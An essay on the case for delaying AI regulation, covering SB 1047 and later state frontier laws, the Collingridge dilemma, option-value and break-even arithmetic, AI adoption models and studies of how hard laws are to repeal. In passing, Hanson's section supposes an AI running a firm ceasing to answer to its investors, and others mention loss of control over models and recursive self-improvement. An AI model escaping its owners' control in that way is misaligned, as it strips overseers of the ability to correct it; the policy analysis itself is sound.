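# Premature AI Regulation: The Case for Waiting and Its Limits

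## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Premature regulation is a binding rule that lawmakers adopt before they know enough about a technology to target the rule well. Some economists, lawyers and policy analysts want governments to put off broad artificial intelligence (AI) laws until the dangers are clearer, because an early law is hard to undo. They argue that it may entrench a mistaken view of the danger, protect leading companies, push development abroad, or discredit later safety laws. Their opponents answer that waiting can also have irreversible results, because nobody can recall a dangerous capability once a developer has released it or somebody has copied it.

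The dispute became practical in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Narrower state laws followed in 2025 and 2026, while the technology continued to advance quickly. In November 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that people in AI policy circles, who had once asked quietly whether it is "too late to avert disaster", were now asking much more loudly.

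### The four premises

Advocates of waiting word their case differently, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Lawmakers know little today about which AI systems will do serious harm, and by what route.
2. They will know a good deal more later.
3. Early rules are hard to amend or repeal, even once the reasons for them have gone.
4. If a serious danger appears, there will still be time to act.

It follows that lawmakers should hold off on broad, binding rules until the evidence is better.

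The conclusion depends on all four premises. If legislatures could easily repeal a bad rule, they could pass their best guess now and correct it later, so ignorance would be no reason to wait. If they learned nothing by waiting, a late law would be as badly aimed as an early one. If the danger arrived first, a well-aimed law would be no use. Even when all four premises hold, how long to wait and which kinds of rule to delay depend on how fast lawmakers learn compared with how fast the danger grows.

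The argument for waiting does not deny the risk from AI. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only to people who think the danger may be real and want the eventual law to be a good one. Someone certain that AI is harmless would consider a rule a mistake at any date, and so has no use for the argument.

### Who argues for waiting, and how far they go

The economist Robin Hanson published an early version of the argument, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2022. He was arguing against early work on how to control AI, but much of his reasoning also applies to legislation. Hanson starts from a scenario in which AI develops like earlier broad technologies such as energy or transport. Many competing suppliers sell systems of similar ability, the abilities grow gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. AIs would then do harm mainly through roles that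 humans already fill, such as employer, supplier or soldier, and competition limits the harm that people do in those roles today. If an AI running a firm stopped answering to its investors, the situation would resemble a management coup, which owners have long known how to handle. Liability insurance could cover harm to bystanders.

Hanson draws two reasons for patience from this picture. Engineers have usually needed to know in detail how a system performs concrete tasks before they could control it, and in 2022 nobody knew this about the AI systems that worried people. Money invested now will also pay for much more analysis later, once there is something definite to analyse.

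Hanson acknowledges that his argument assumes gradual progress. If progress is "lumpy", so that a single breakthrough could put one system far ahead of the others, problems will not arrive slowly enough for people to handle them in turn. He associates that view with the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom and thinks it doesn't fit the history of innovation. Evidence from late 2026 is less favorable to his gradual scenario. Hashim and colleagues describe signs from Anthropic and OpenAI that the companies are very close to "recursive self-improvement", the point at which an AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. This would not require the single breakthrough that Hanson doubts. If each successor took less time to develop, that would be enough to break his assumption that abilities grow no faster than customers can put them to use. An investment meant to pay for safety would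 not help if it matured after the danger arrived.

The policy analyst Dean Ball applied the case for waiting to California's SB 1047, which he called "simply premature" in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024. He argued that a later law could be based on evidence and target the most likely risks. The same evidence, he thought, would probably prompt the federal government to act, and it was better placed than California to do so. He also disliked the precedent of regulating a new technology on almost entirely speculative grounds. Ball accepted that proof of catastrophic risk might come soon, but he thought delay would be fatal only if a sudden jump in capability, a loss of control over the models and government indifference all occurred together.

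Ball supports some regulation. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulators supervise the large businesses that build the most powerful models, much as they supervise banks and insurers, instead of writing rules around the features of particular models. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worries "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world that people want to avoid. He spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan, and in 2026 he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a frontier policy team at the company.

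Two legal academics would legislate even less. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, write that "AI's risks are real" but would have courts handle most of them through the common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence, defective products and defamation. For example, a court hearing a claim over a chatbot's false statement can ask who was at fault for publishing it, as courts already do in defamation cases. Where existing law leaves a true gap, they accept narrow, temporary statutes, for instance with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. But they doubt that legislators will write such statutes, because voters reward visible action. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is "a defense of doing less", though he says there that law should sometimes respond to new technology with changes that are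 "rare, modest, and general".

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, is the hardest of the group to place. His essay *A Moving Target* appeared in July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht welcomed the vote because governments might need to act urgently at any point. He supports transparency rules, whistleblower protection and outside testing of models. Yet he thinks nobody knows enough to write comprehensive regulation, because the technical paradigm it would have to describe keeps shifting, and he fears that a wrong attempt would "calcify misguided barriers". He does not share the confidence that waiting leaves time to act. He warns that the effects of AI on jobs, growth or safety might become clear only "once it's already too late". His essay therefore supports delaying comprehensive regulation but weakens the case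 for any general promise to wait.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The reasoning predates the debate over AI regulation. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He described a dilemma with two parts. The information problem is that, while a technology is young and easy to change, people cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. The power problem is that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) trace how later writers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his thinking.

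Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Seventy years later the harms were plain, but the car was very hard to change. The philosopher Marvin Croy formalized the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). One can try to control a technology early, by predicting its consequences, or late, by reacting to them. Early control fails because the predictions are unreliable, and late control fails because the technology has become rigid, so control fails either way. A mature technology is rigid because changing it requires changing many others that have grown up around it.

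The dilemma by itself favours neither side, since the information problem supports waiting as much as the power problem supports acting now. A case for waiting also needs the premise that laws, too, become entrenched. Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes are "sticky" because companies rearrange their business around a new law and the people who work on compliance become a constituency for keeping it. AI and AI law may therefore both be becoming entrenched at the same time. Collingridge's reasoning cannot determine which does so faster or which is harder to reverse, because the answers depend on the particulars of AI and legislatures.

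*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. Those same steps make it hard to control, so lawmakers who wait for evidence from deployment lose some of the time and power they were counting on.

Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and corrected at little cost. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. This advice counts against both a detailed AI statute with no expiry date and the release of a powerful open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes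 so that anyone can copy and run it.

Croy objected that corrigibility costs money, and that early in a technology's development nobody can estimate how much of it to buy. In 1908 no one could have priced a system to monitor air pollution from cars. Some ability to predict is therefore necessary, and Croy argues that people usually have some, because knowledge comes by degrees and most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This describes AI better than either extreme does. Unlike the motorists of 1908, lawmakers in 2024 could already name the main threats, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Ball himself found it believable that a model might go quickly from being of little use in such attacks to being very useful. But lawmakers didn't have a sound idea of how likely this was or when it might happen.

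Larry Downes popularised a related idea, the pacing problem, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), where he argued that technology grows exponentially while legal and social systems change step by step. Dickinson and Frazier see this gap as a reason for restraint, because a rule written for older systems will end up governing newer ones.

The same gap is also a reason to start early, because a slow legislature that starts late will finish even later. Illinois, for example, enacted its law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, in July 2026, but the audits in it become compulsory only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Ball had estimated that policymakers would need to notice a dangerous turn and respond within some 6 to 18 months. On the Illinois timetable, nearly all of that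 time would pass between the governor's signature and the first audit. Ball replies that governments can move much faster when they feel threatened, as they did within weeks during the pandemic. That may be so, but laws that governments write in an emergency may not be the careful, evidence-based ones that advocates of waiting want.

### The rules in dispute

Seven measures supply most of the evidence in this debate.

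- The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, grades its duties by the risk of the use to which people put an AI system, with separate duties for general-purpose models.
- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set up what Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) calls a government-wide approach to responsible AI, and it required frontier developers to report to the federal government.
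- The Colorado AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, took aim at discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and AI Law Tracker lists it with a date of 1 January 2027, after lawmakers put off its start.
- California's SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed safety duties on the developers of very large models to prevent catastrophic harm.
- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes as the successor to SB 1047, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
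- New York's RAISE Act became the second state law of this kind on 19 December 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* records, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it close to California's.
- The Illinois frontier law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one in the United States to require independent audits of AI companies' safety practices, according to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

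The laws of California, New York and Illinois share a template. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a compute threshold), and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

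John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He accepts the pacing problem, that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, but concludes from it that states should start with mandatory transparency, not that they should have waited.

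## When waiting is worth more than acting: the arithmetic

Each of the four premises behind the case for waiting is a matter of degree. Lawmakers may learn a lot or a little by waiting, and a bad law may be nearly permanent or only somewhat hard to repeal. Deciding between acting and waiting requires putting these quantities on the same scale. Economists began to do this in 1974, when they worked out the option value of a delay, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

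### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered the development of a natural area, a permanent change with uncertain later consequences. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

Suppose that developing a piece of land brings in 10 in the first period and either +100 or −80 in the second, with equal chances. Developing at once is worth 10 + 50 − 40 = 20 on average, so it looks worthwhile. But a planner who waits to learn which outcome it will be, and develops only if it is good, can expect 50. A planner who waits but learns nothing can expect only 10 from developing in the second period. The chance to learn before committing is therefore worth 40.

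If the first period of development brought in 45 instead of 10, developing at once would be worth 55, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed waiting is always better. Irreversibility lowers the value of an action, but the action may still be worth taking.

AEI's *The Value of Waiting* applies this reasoning to AI bills. It borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance, where a company has the right, but not the obligation, to take up a business opportunity later. On this view, a legislature that waits keeps the option to regulate later, and the pacing problem is often a reason to wait.

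One weakness of the comparison is that an option is worth something only if its holder can use it in time. *Radical Optionality* argues that a government will need years to build the institutions to oversee very powerful AI, so it can't wait until such systems exist to start. A legislature with no expert staff and no way to test models may be unable to regulate in time, which would make waiting worth less than the legislature thinks.

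### When both choices are hard to reverse

Only development is permanent in Arrow and Fisher's problem, but with AI both the law and the harm may be permanent. Environmental economists met the same difficulty with pollution. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), Pindyck describes two opposing irreversibilities. A policy forces companies to spend money they can't get back, for example on equipment to clean their smoke, which is a reason to wait, but pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act. Pindyck also reports a result by the economist Charles Kolstad that, once some of the policy's cost is unrecoverable, economists can't tell from theory alone whether uncertainty calls for more or less pollution control today.

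Three years later Pindyck (2001) worked through an example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy costs $2 billion and ends a stream of pollution. In ten years people will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year, which are equally likely. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the policy by $0.5 billion. Yet waiting the ten years is better by $87 million, because the government then avoids spending $2 billion if the problem turns out to be minor.

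Small changes reverse this result. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. If the pollution clears at 2% but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by cancelling it, acting now is worth $98 million more.

Pindyck also found that wider uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting, even when it makes the worst outcome worse. When he changed the two possible damages to $0 and $40, keeping the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. That advantage depends on how much a government would regret the policy if the problem turned out to be mild, which he called a "good news principle".

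Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that "political inflexibility" and unrecoverable spending both make policies hard to reverse, and that together they often matter more than the permanence of the environmental damage. That finding is about pollution and may not apply to a technology that could do much greater harm much faster.

### The break-even condition

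The same method gives a simple test for an AI law. A legislature can pass a rule now, or it can wait one period, find out whether the danger is real, and pass a rule only if it is. Seven quantities decide which is better:

- p, the chance that the danger is real;
- e, the chance that an early rule is well aimed;
- d, the chance that, if the danger is real, the harm comes before a late rule does;
- H, the size of that harm;
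- c, the cost of the rule in the first period;
- C, the cost of the rule afterwards;
- r, the chance that lawmakers repeal the rule if the danger proves unreal.

Suppose a well-aimed rule prevents all the harm and a badly aimed one prevents none. Suppose also that lawmakers know the truth by the end of the first period, and that any rule they write or correct at that point works.

If they wait, they face the early harm whenever the danger is real, and then pay for a late rule. The expected cost is

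p·d·H + p·C.

If they act, they pay c at once. They suffer the early harm only if the danger is real and the rule is badly aimed. They pay C if the danger is real, and also if it is unreal but the rule survives. The expected cost is

c + p·(1 − e)·d·H + p·C + (1 − p)·(1 − r)·C.

The term p·C appears in both lines, because a real danger calls for a rule in the second period either way, so it drops out of the comparison. Acting is better when

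**p·e·d·H > c + (1 − p)·(1 − r)·C.**

This is the break-even condition. The left side is the harm an early rule is expected to prevent. The right side is the burden of having the rule in the first period, plus the expected burden of being stuck with an unneeded rule.

Suppose p is 10%, e is 50%, d is 30%, H is 1,000, c is 5 and C is 50. The left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15. If the chance of repeal is 20%, the right side is 5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 41. The table shows what happens when the harm or the chance of repeal changes.

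| Harm (H) | Chance of repeal (r) | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 15 | 41 | Wait |
| 1,000 | 80% | 15 | 14 | Act |
| 10,000 | 20% | 150 | 41 | Act |
| 10,000 | 80% | 150 | 14 | Act |

These figures are invented to show how the condition works and are not estimates of the risk from AI, but they do show which disagreements matter. With the smaller harm, the choice depends on whether legislatures repeal bad laws, and acting is better only if the chance of repeal is above about 78%. When repeal is unlikely, better drafting would not be enough, because even a perfectly aimed rule would raise the left side only to 30, against 41 on the right. With the larger harm, acting is better even if bad laws are never repealed.

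Many people who want AI laws now think the possible harm from AI is so large that the burden of a needless law hardly matters. The condition supports this reasoning, but it leaves out the possibility that a bad early law makes a good later one less likely.

### Backlash and very large harms

Suppose a badly aimed early rule annoys enough people that it lowers the chance of an adequate later rule by b. Let H₂ be the later harm that an adequate rule would have prevented. The right side of the condition then gains another term:

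p·(1 − e)·b·H₂.

This term grows with the stakes, just as the left side does. Suppose H and H₂ are both 10,000 and the chance of repeal is 20%. If b is 10%, backlash adds 50 to the right side, for a total of 91, and acting is still better because the left side is 150. If b is 40%, backlash adds 200, the total is 241, and waiting is better. If b stays at 40% and both harms are a hundred times larger, the left side becomes 15,000 and the right side 20,041, so waiting is still better, by a much larger margin.

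When both harms are very large and equal, the costs c and C become negligible, and p and the size of the harm cancel out. Acting wins only when

**e·d > (1 − e)·b.**

High stakes alone therefore do not decide whether to act early or wait, and neither does a high chance that the danger is real. If an early rule is as likely to be well aimed as not, acting early is better when the harm is more likely to arrive early than a bad rule is to spoil a later one. If lawmakers aim well 80% of the time and d is still 30%, the left side is 0.24 and the right side cannot exceed 0.2, so no amount of backlash would justify waiting. If they aim well only 20% of the time, waiting is justified once b exceeds 7.5%.

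The case for acting is stronger if the disaster can happen only once. H₂ must then be smaller than H, because it counts only the cases in which the disaster has not already happened. With d at 30%, H₂ would be 30% smaller.

### What each mechanism changes

The mechanisms in the dispute over early AI laws enter this comparison in different places.

| Mechanism | What it changes | Which choice it favours |
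|---|---|---|
| Legislatures seldom repeal laws | Lowers r | Waiting |
| Lawmakers write a mistaken picture of the danger into law | Lowers e | Waiting |
| The law protects leading companies | Raises C, and lowers r if those companies defend the law | Waiting |
| Developers move abroad | Lowers the share of H that the rule prevents, and raises c and C | Waiting |
| A bad rule discredits later ones | Raises b | Waiting |
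| Developers release models that nobody can recall | Raises d and H | Acting |
| Lawmakers add a sunset clause | Raises r | Acting |

Some of these effects are large enough to change the answer by themselves. In the example with a harm of 1,000 and an 80% chance of repeal, acting was better than waiting by 15 to 14. If a quarter of the rule's effect were lost because developers moved abroad, the 15 would fall to about 11 and waiting would be better.

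Sticky laws cause problems beyond the difficulty of repeal. The quantity r covers only a rule that nobody needs. A rule against a real danger may be badly aimed and hard to amend, which makes a better one harder to pass. This effect enters the condition through b, as backlash does, even if the public feels no resentment.

The condition assumes that a late rule will be adequate, which favours waiting. Suppose instead that lawmakers who wait get the rule right only with probability q. A well-aimed early rule then also protects people in the second period, which adds p·e·(1 − q)·H₂ to the left side. When the later harm is large, even modest doubts about the quality of late rules strongly favour acting. Whether waiting leads lawmakers to write better rules therefore matters as much as whether they repeal bad ones.

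### How fast AI should spread while people learn

The arithmetic so far assumes that information arrives by itself at the end of the first period. Two economic models of AI make different assumptions about where information comes from and lead to opposite advice. Both are about how fast an economy should adopt AI, not when a legislature should pass a law, but their advice has consequences for law.

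Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. Nobody knows whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. This learning depends only on time, not on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

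A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed term is the lasting loss to a sector that is stuck, where δ measures the damage and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

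Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up as the fear of a disaster fades. In one numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. Faster growth lengthens the wait because the damage from a disaster also grows faster, while the benefits of the technology lie so far in the future that a short delay loses little.

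The result holds only if damages are large. If the technology's benefits exceed its damages even after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The equations also require the technology's growth rate to be lower than the rate at which people discount the future, which would rule out the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

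Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he supposes that people discover harms by using AI in the real world. The 2024 draft has two periods. The chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals adoption in that period as a share of full adoption, so it rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

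Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. The chance that it is harmful is 40%, and a gain in the second period counts for 0.9 of a gain today. Adopting AI fully in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2), but people learn whether it is harmful. If it is safe, they keep it, which adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54 to the expected total. If it is harmful, they drop it. The expected total is 0.34, which is better than the zero they would get by never trying it.

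Now suppose that a laboratory could supply the same information without anyone using AI. Waiting would then be better, because people could avoid the loss of 0.2 and still collect the 0.54. The only change is the source of the information, which is also where the two models differ.

Irreversibility also matters, but it doesn't explain why they differ. If people in the example could not give up a harmful AI, full adoption would lose 0.38, and Gans would not recommend it. He compares the cases below with a world in which nobody learns anything before the second period. An optimist here is someone who expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

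| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

Pessimists may adopt AI faster because a limited trial can be worth its risk. In the example, when the chance of harm is 35%, the best choice is to adopt AI at a little under half of full scale, even though nobody could undo that adoption.

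The disagreement predates the debate over AI regulation. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "dependent" learning, which requires development, from "independent" learning, which does not. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea off California, but a forest's plants can be tested for medical uses without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann wrote that which kind of learning applies is an empirical question, as is how much development it takes to get the information. If a little development is enough, the case for learning by doing supports only a small trial.

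For AI the answer probably differs from one danger to another. Gans thinks that laboratory tests work where a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as with medicines, but less well where the outcome depends on how people respond, as with the effect of AI on students. By the same reasoning, testing a model before release can show a good deal about whether it helps someone plan a cyberattack, but much less about how it affects schools. The dangers that people would least like to discover through use are often ones they can test for, although a test can miss a capability that users later find.

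Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work. Others have since studied limited or gradual release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, whose results would determine whether the public gets the system. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning and finds that the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how fast a technology can scale up, adjusted as evidence comes in. Gans has also moved in this direction, finding in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that withholding a system, releasing it in stages or releasing it at once can each be best, depending on the circumstances.

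Neither of the original models supports leaving AI unregulated. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt the technology too fast when they do not bear all of the damage, so slowing adoption to learn about it requires early intervention, such as a tax on use or a temporary ban in the sectors where harm would be greatest. Gans's advice is compatible with light rules at the start, but it works only if the government can cut back a harmful use soon after discovering it. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans favours liability after the fact over bans in advance in many cases, a position close to that of the lawyers who would leave AI to the courts.

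Learning through use also complicates the break-even condition, which assumes that lawmakers learn equally fast whether they act or wait. A law that keeps AI out of use may delay evidence that the law is unnecessary, while requiring developers to report serious incidents, as California's SB 53 does, may bring evidence sooner.

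## How hard rules are to amend or repeal

Advocates of waiting assume that lawmakers seldom undo a rule. If they are right, r, the chance of repeal in the break-even condition, is small. Since the 1970s, political scientists have measured how long agencies, programs, statutes and presidential orders last, and their results support the assumption for some kinds of rule but contradict it for others. AI rules have a short record of their own, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

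### Why rules stick

A legislature that wants to repeal a law has to go through the same steps it took to pass it. In Washington that means a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature, so any one of the three can block a repeal. The more they disagree, the harder repeal becomes. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that a federal agency's risk of closure is about twice as high when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. Major laws are also less likely to be repealed as the House and Senate move further apart politically, according to *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, an article on LegBranch, a website about the US Congress.

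Laws also gain defenders, because people who receive a benefit know what they would lose, while the gains from repeal are usually spread thinly over everyone else. Social programs are therefore conventionally thought to be extremely hard to dismantle. Scheffler (2024) offers the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, as evidence against this view. Congress or the courts have repealed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect. In 1989 Congress repealed a whole program, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, only a year after passing it, which Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* describes as a rare event. The act gave older Americans new health benefits and charged the better-off among them a surtax to pay for them. The people who owed the surtax organized more effectively than those who stood to gain.

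AI safety laws may have the same weakness. They benefit the public, who will never know which accident a rule prevented, while the costs fall on a small number of companies with lawyers and lobbyists. Lasting support for these laws would have to come from other groups. These could be compliance staff, as Dickinson and Frazier expect, or the auditors whom AI companies in Illinois will have to hire from 2028.

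Companies that have already spent money on compliance are another source of support for a law. A company that has built a reporting system saves little when lawmakers abolish the duty to report, and it may prefer that its competitors keep bearing the cost. But how much companies spend depends partly on how long they expect the law to last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress amends some major laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. In a summary of their later work, they note that people who expect Congress to repeal or revise a law have good reason not to invest in complying with it. Companies therefore invest more in complying with laws that look permanent, which gives those laws more defenders and helps them last.

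When one jurisdiction copies another's law, correcting the original is no longer enough. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of California's 1975 flammability rule for furniture, which became in effect a national standard and spread possibly toxic flame retardants through American homes. California did not replace the rule until 2013. California, New York and Illinois now share a template for their laws on frontier developers, so if its threshold of 10^26 operations turns out to be wrong, three legislatures will have to change it.

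A decision to delay or repeal a rule can also spread from one government to another. Colorado modelled its 2024 act on the EU's system of grading AI by risk, then replaced the act in 2026. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin attributes the change to a wider worry about overregulation, and lists the EU's agreement to delay its own law as one sign of that worry.

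### Whether agency rules have ossified

Legislatures often leave the details of a law to an agency, hoping it can update them faster. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that wants to amend or repeal a rule generally has to follow the same steps as for a new one. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and justifies its final text, which opponents can then challenge in court. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that courts, presidents and Congress had added so many demands, such as cost-benefit analyses and White House review, that rulemaking had "ossified", with agencies taking years to finish a rule and then being reluctant to reopen it. If McGarity is right, handing a compute threshold to an agency would do little to keep it current.

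Few people had tested this idea against data. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested it on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and wrote that their results "largely disconfirm" it. Agencies issued a sizeable number of rules, and did so fairly quickly. Procedural demands even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect may fade or reverse for proposals that have been pending a long time. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, then studied the years from 1950 to 1990. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites an earlier study that raised doubts, in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong (1992) examined 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules and found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

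*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the 2012 article, disputes that article's standard for when rulemaking takes too long. It argues that one way to decide is to ask the people who know whether agencies can still carry out their missions, and that a "veritable army" of them consider ossification a serious problem.

The two sides may be describing different rules. A count of finished rules includes many routine ones and omits any that an agency never attempted because the process looked too burdensome. The counts suggest that procedure alone won't stop an agency from revising a reporting form. They are weaker evidence that an agency could make a contested change, such as dropping a compute threshold that some companies have come to like, because contested changes draw more comments, analyses and lawsuits.

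### Which instruments are easier to reverse

The formal steps give a rough order, from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Instrument | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|
| Executive order | The signature of the current president |
| Agency rule | A new round of proposal, comment and justification, and often a court case |
| State statute | Votes in the legislature, often by simple majority, and the governor's signature |
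| Federal statute | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president |
| EU regulation | A proposal from the European Commission, then the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments |
| Treaty | The consent of the other parties to amend it, though one country can often withdraw alone |

Lewis's data support one part of this ranking. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those a president or department set up by executive action.

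Thrower (2017) notes in *To Revoke or Not Revoke* that later administrations can easily change executive orders but leave most of them alone. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year and amended 8. Barack Obama revoked 9 of Bush's and amended 4, and in 2017 Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's and amended 2. About three quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked.

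Some of those orders last because nobody bothers to remove them. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 at once, most of which had long since served their purpose. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that an order can also last by strengthening a weak interest group and softening opposition to the policy. An executive order on AI would therefore be hardest to reverse if it built up an industry or a profession before the next president took office.

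Treaties, at the bottom of the table, are also hard to rank. Amending one can take decades, but withdrawing can be much faster. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

### How long agencies, programs and laws last

The belief that government never gives anything up owes much to Herbert Kaufman, who in 1976 compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 421 agencies he counted, 27 had closed, about 15% of those that existed in 1923. Lewis objected that this method was bound to make agencies look durable, because it missed every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. It also covered only agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to close than others.

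Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997 (59%, although the article gives 62%). A change of party was one of the main causes. An agency's risk of closure rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and more than tripled when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other.

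These figures overstate how easily rules disappear, because an agency's work often continues after the agency closes. Lewis counted an agency as closed if it lost its name, its place in government and part of its function, even when its staff carried on elsewhere. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, and created the Surface Transportation Board to take over what remained of its duties.

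Studies of programs and statutes also find that survival depends on party politics. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) linked the survival of federal programs to the party coalitions in later Congresses. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals of statutes between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years, including the 1999 repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated commercial from investment banking since 1933. The count doesn't give the share of major laws that Congress repealed. LegBranch reports that repeal is most likely when a united party has just won a majority after a long time in the minority, and that Congress repeals tax laws and wartime laws more readily than others.

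LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), an analysis of landmark laws, found that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes, then falls steadily. If AI laws follow the same pattern, all of them are still in the period of rising risk.

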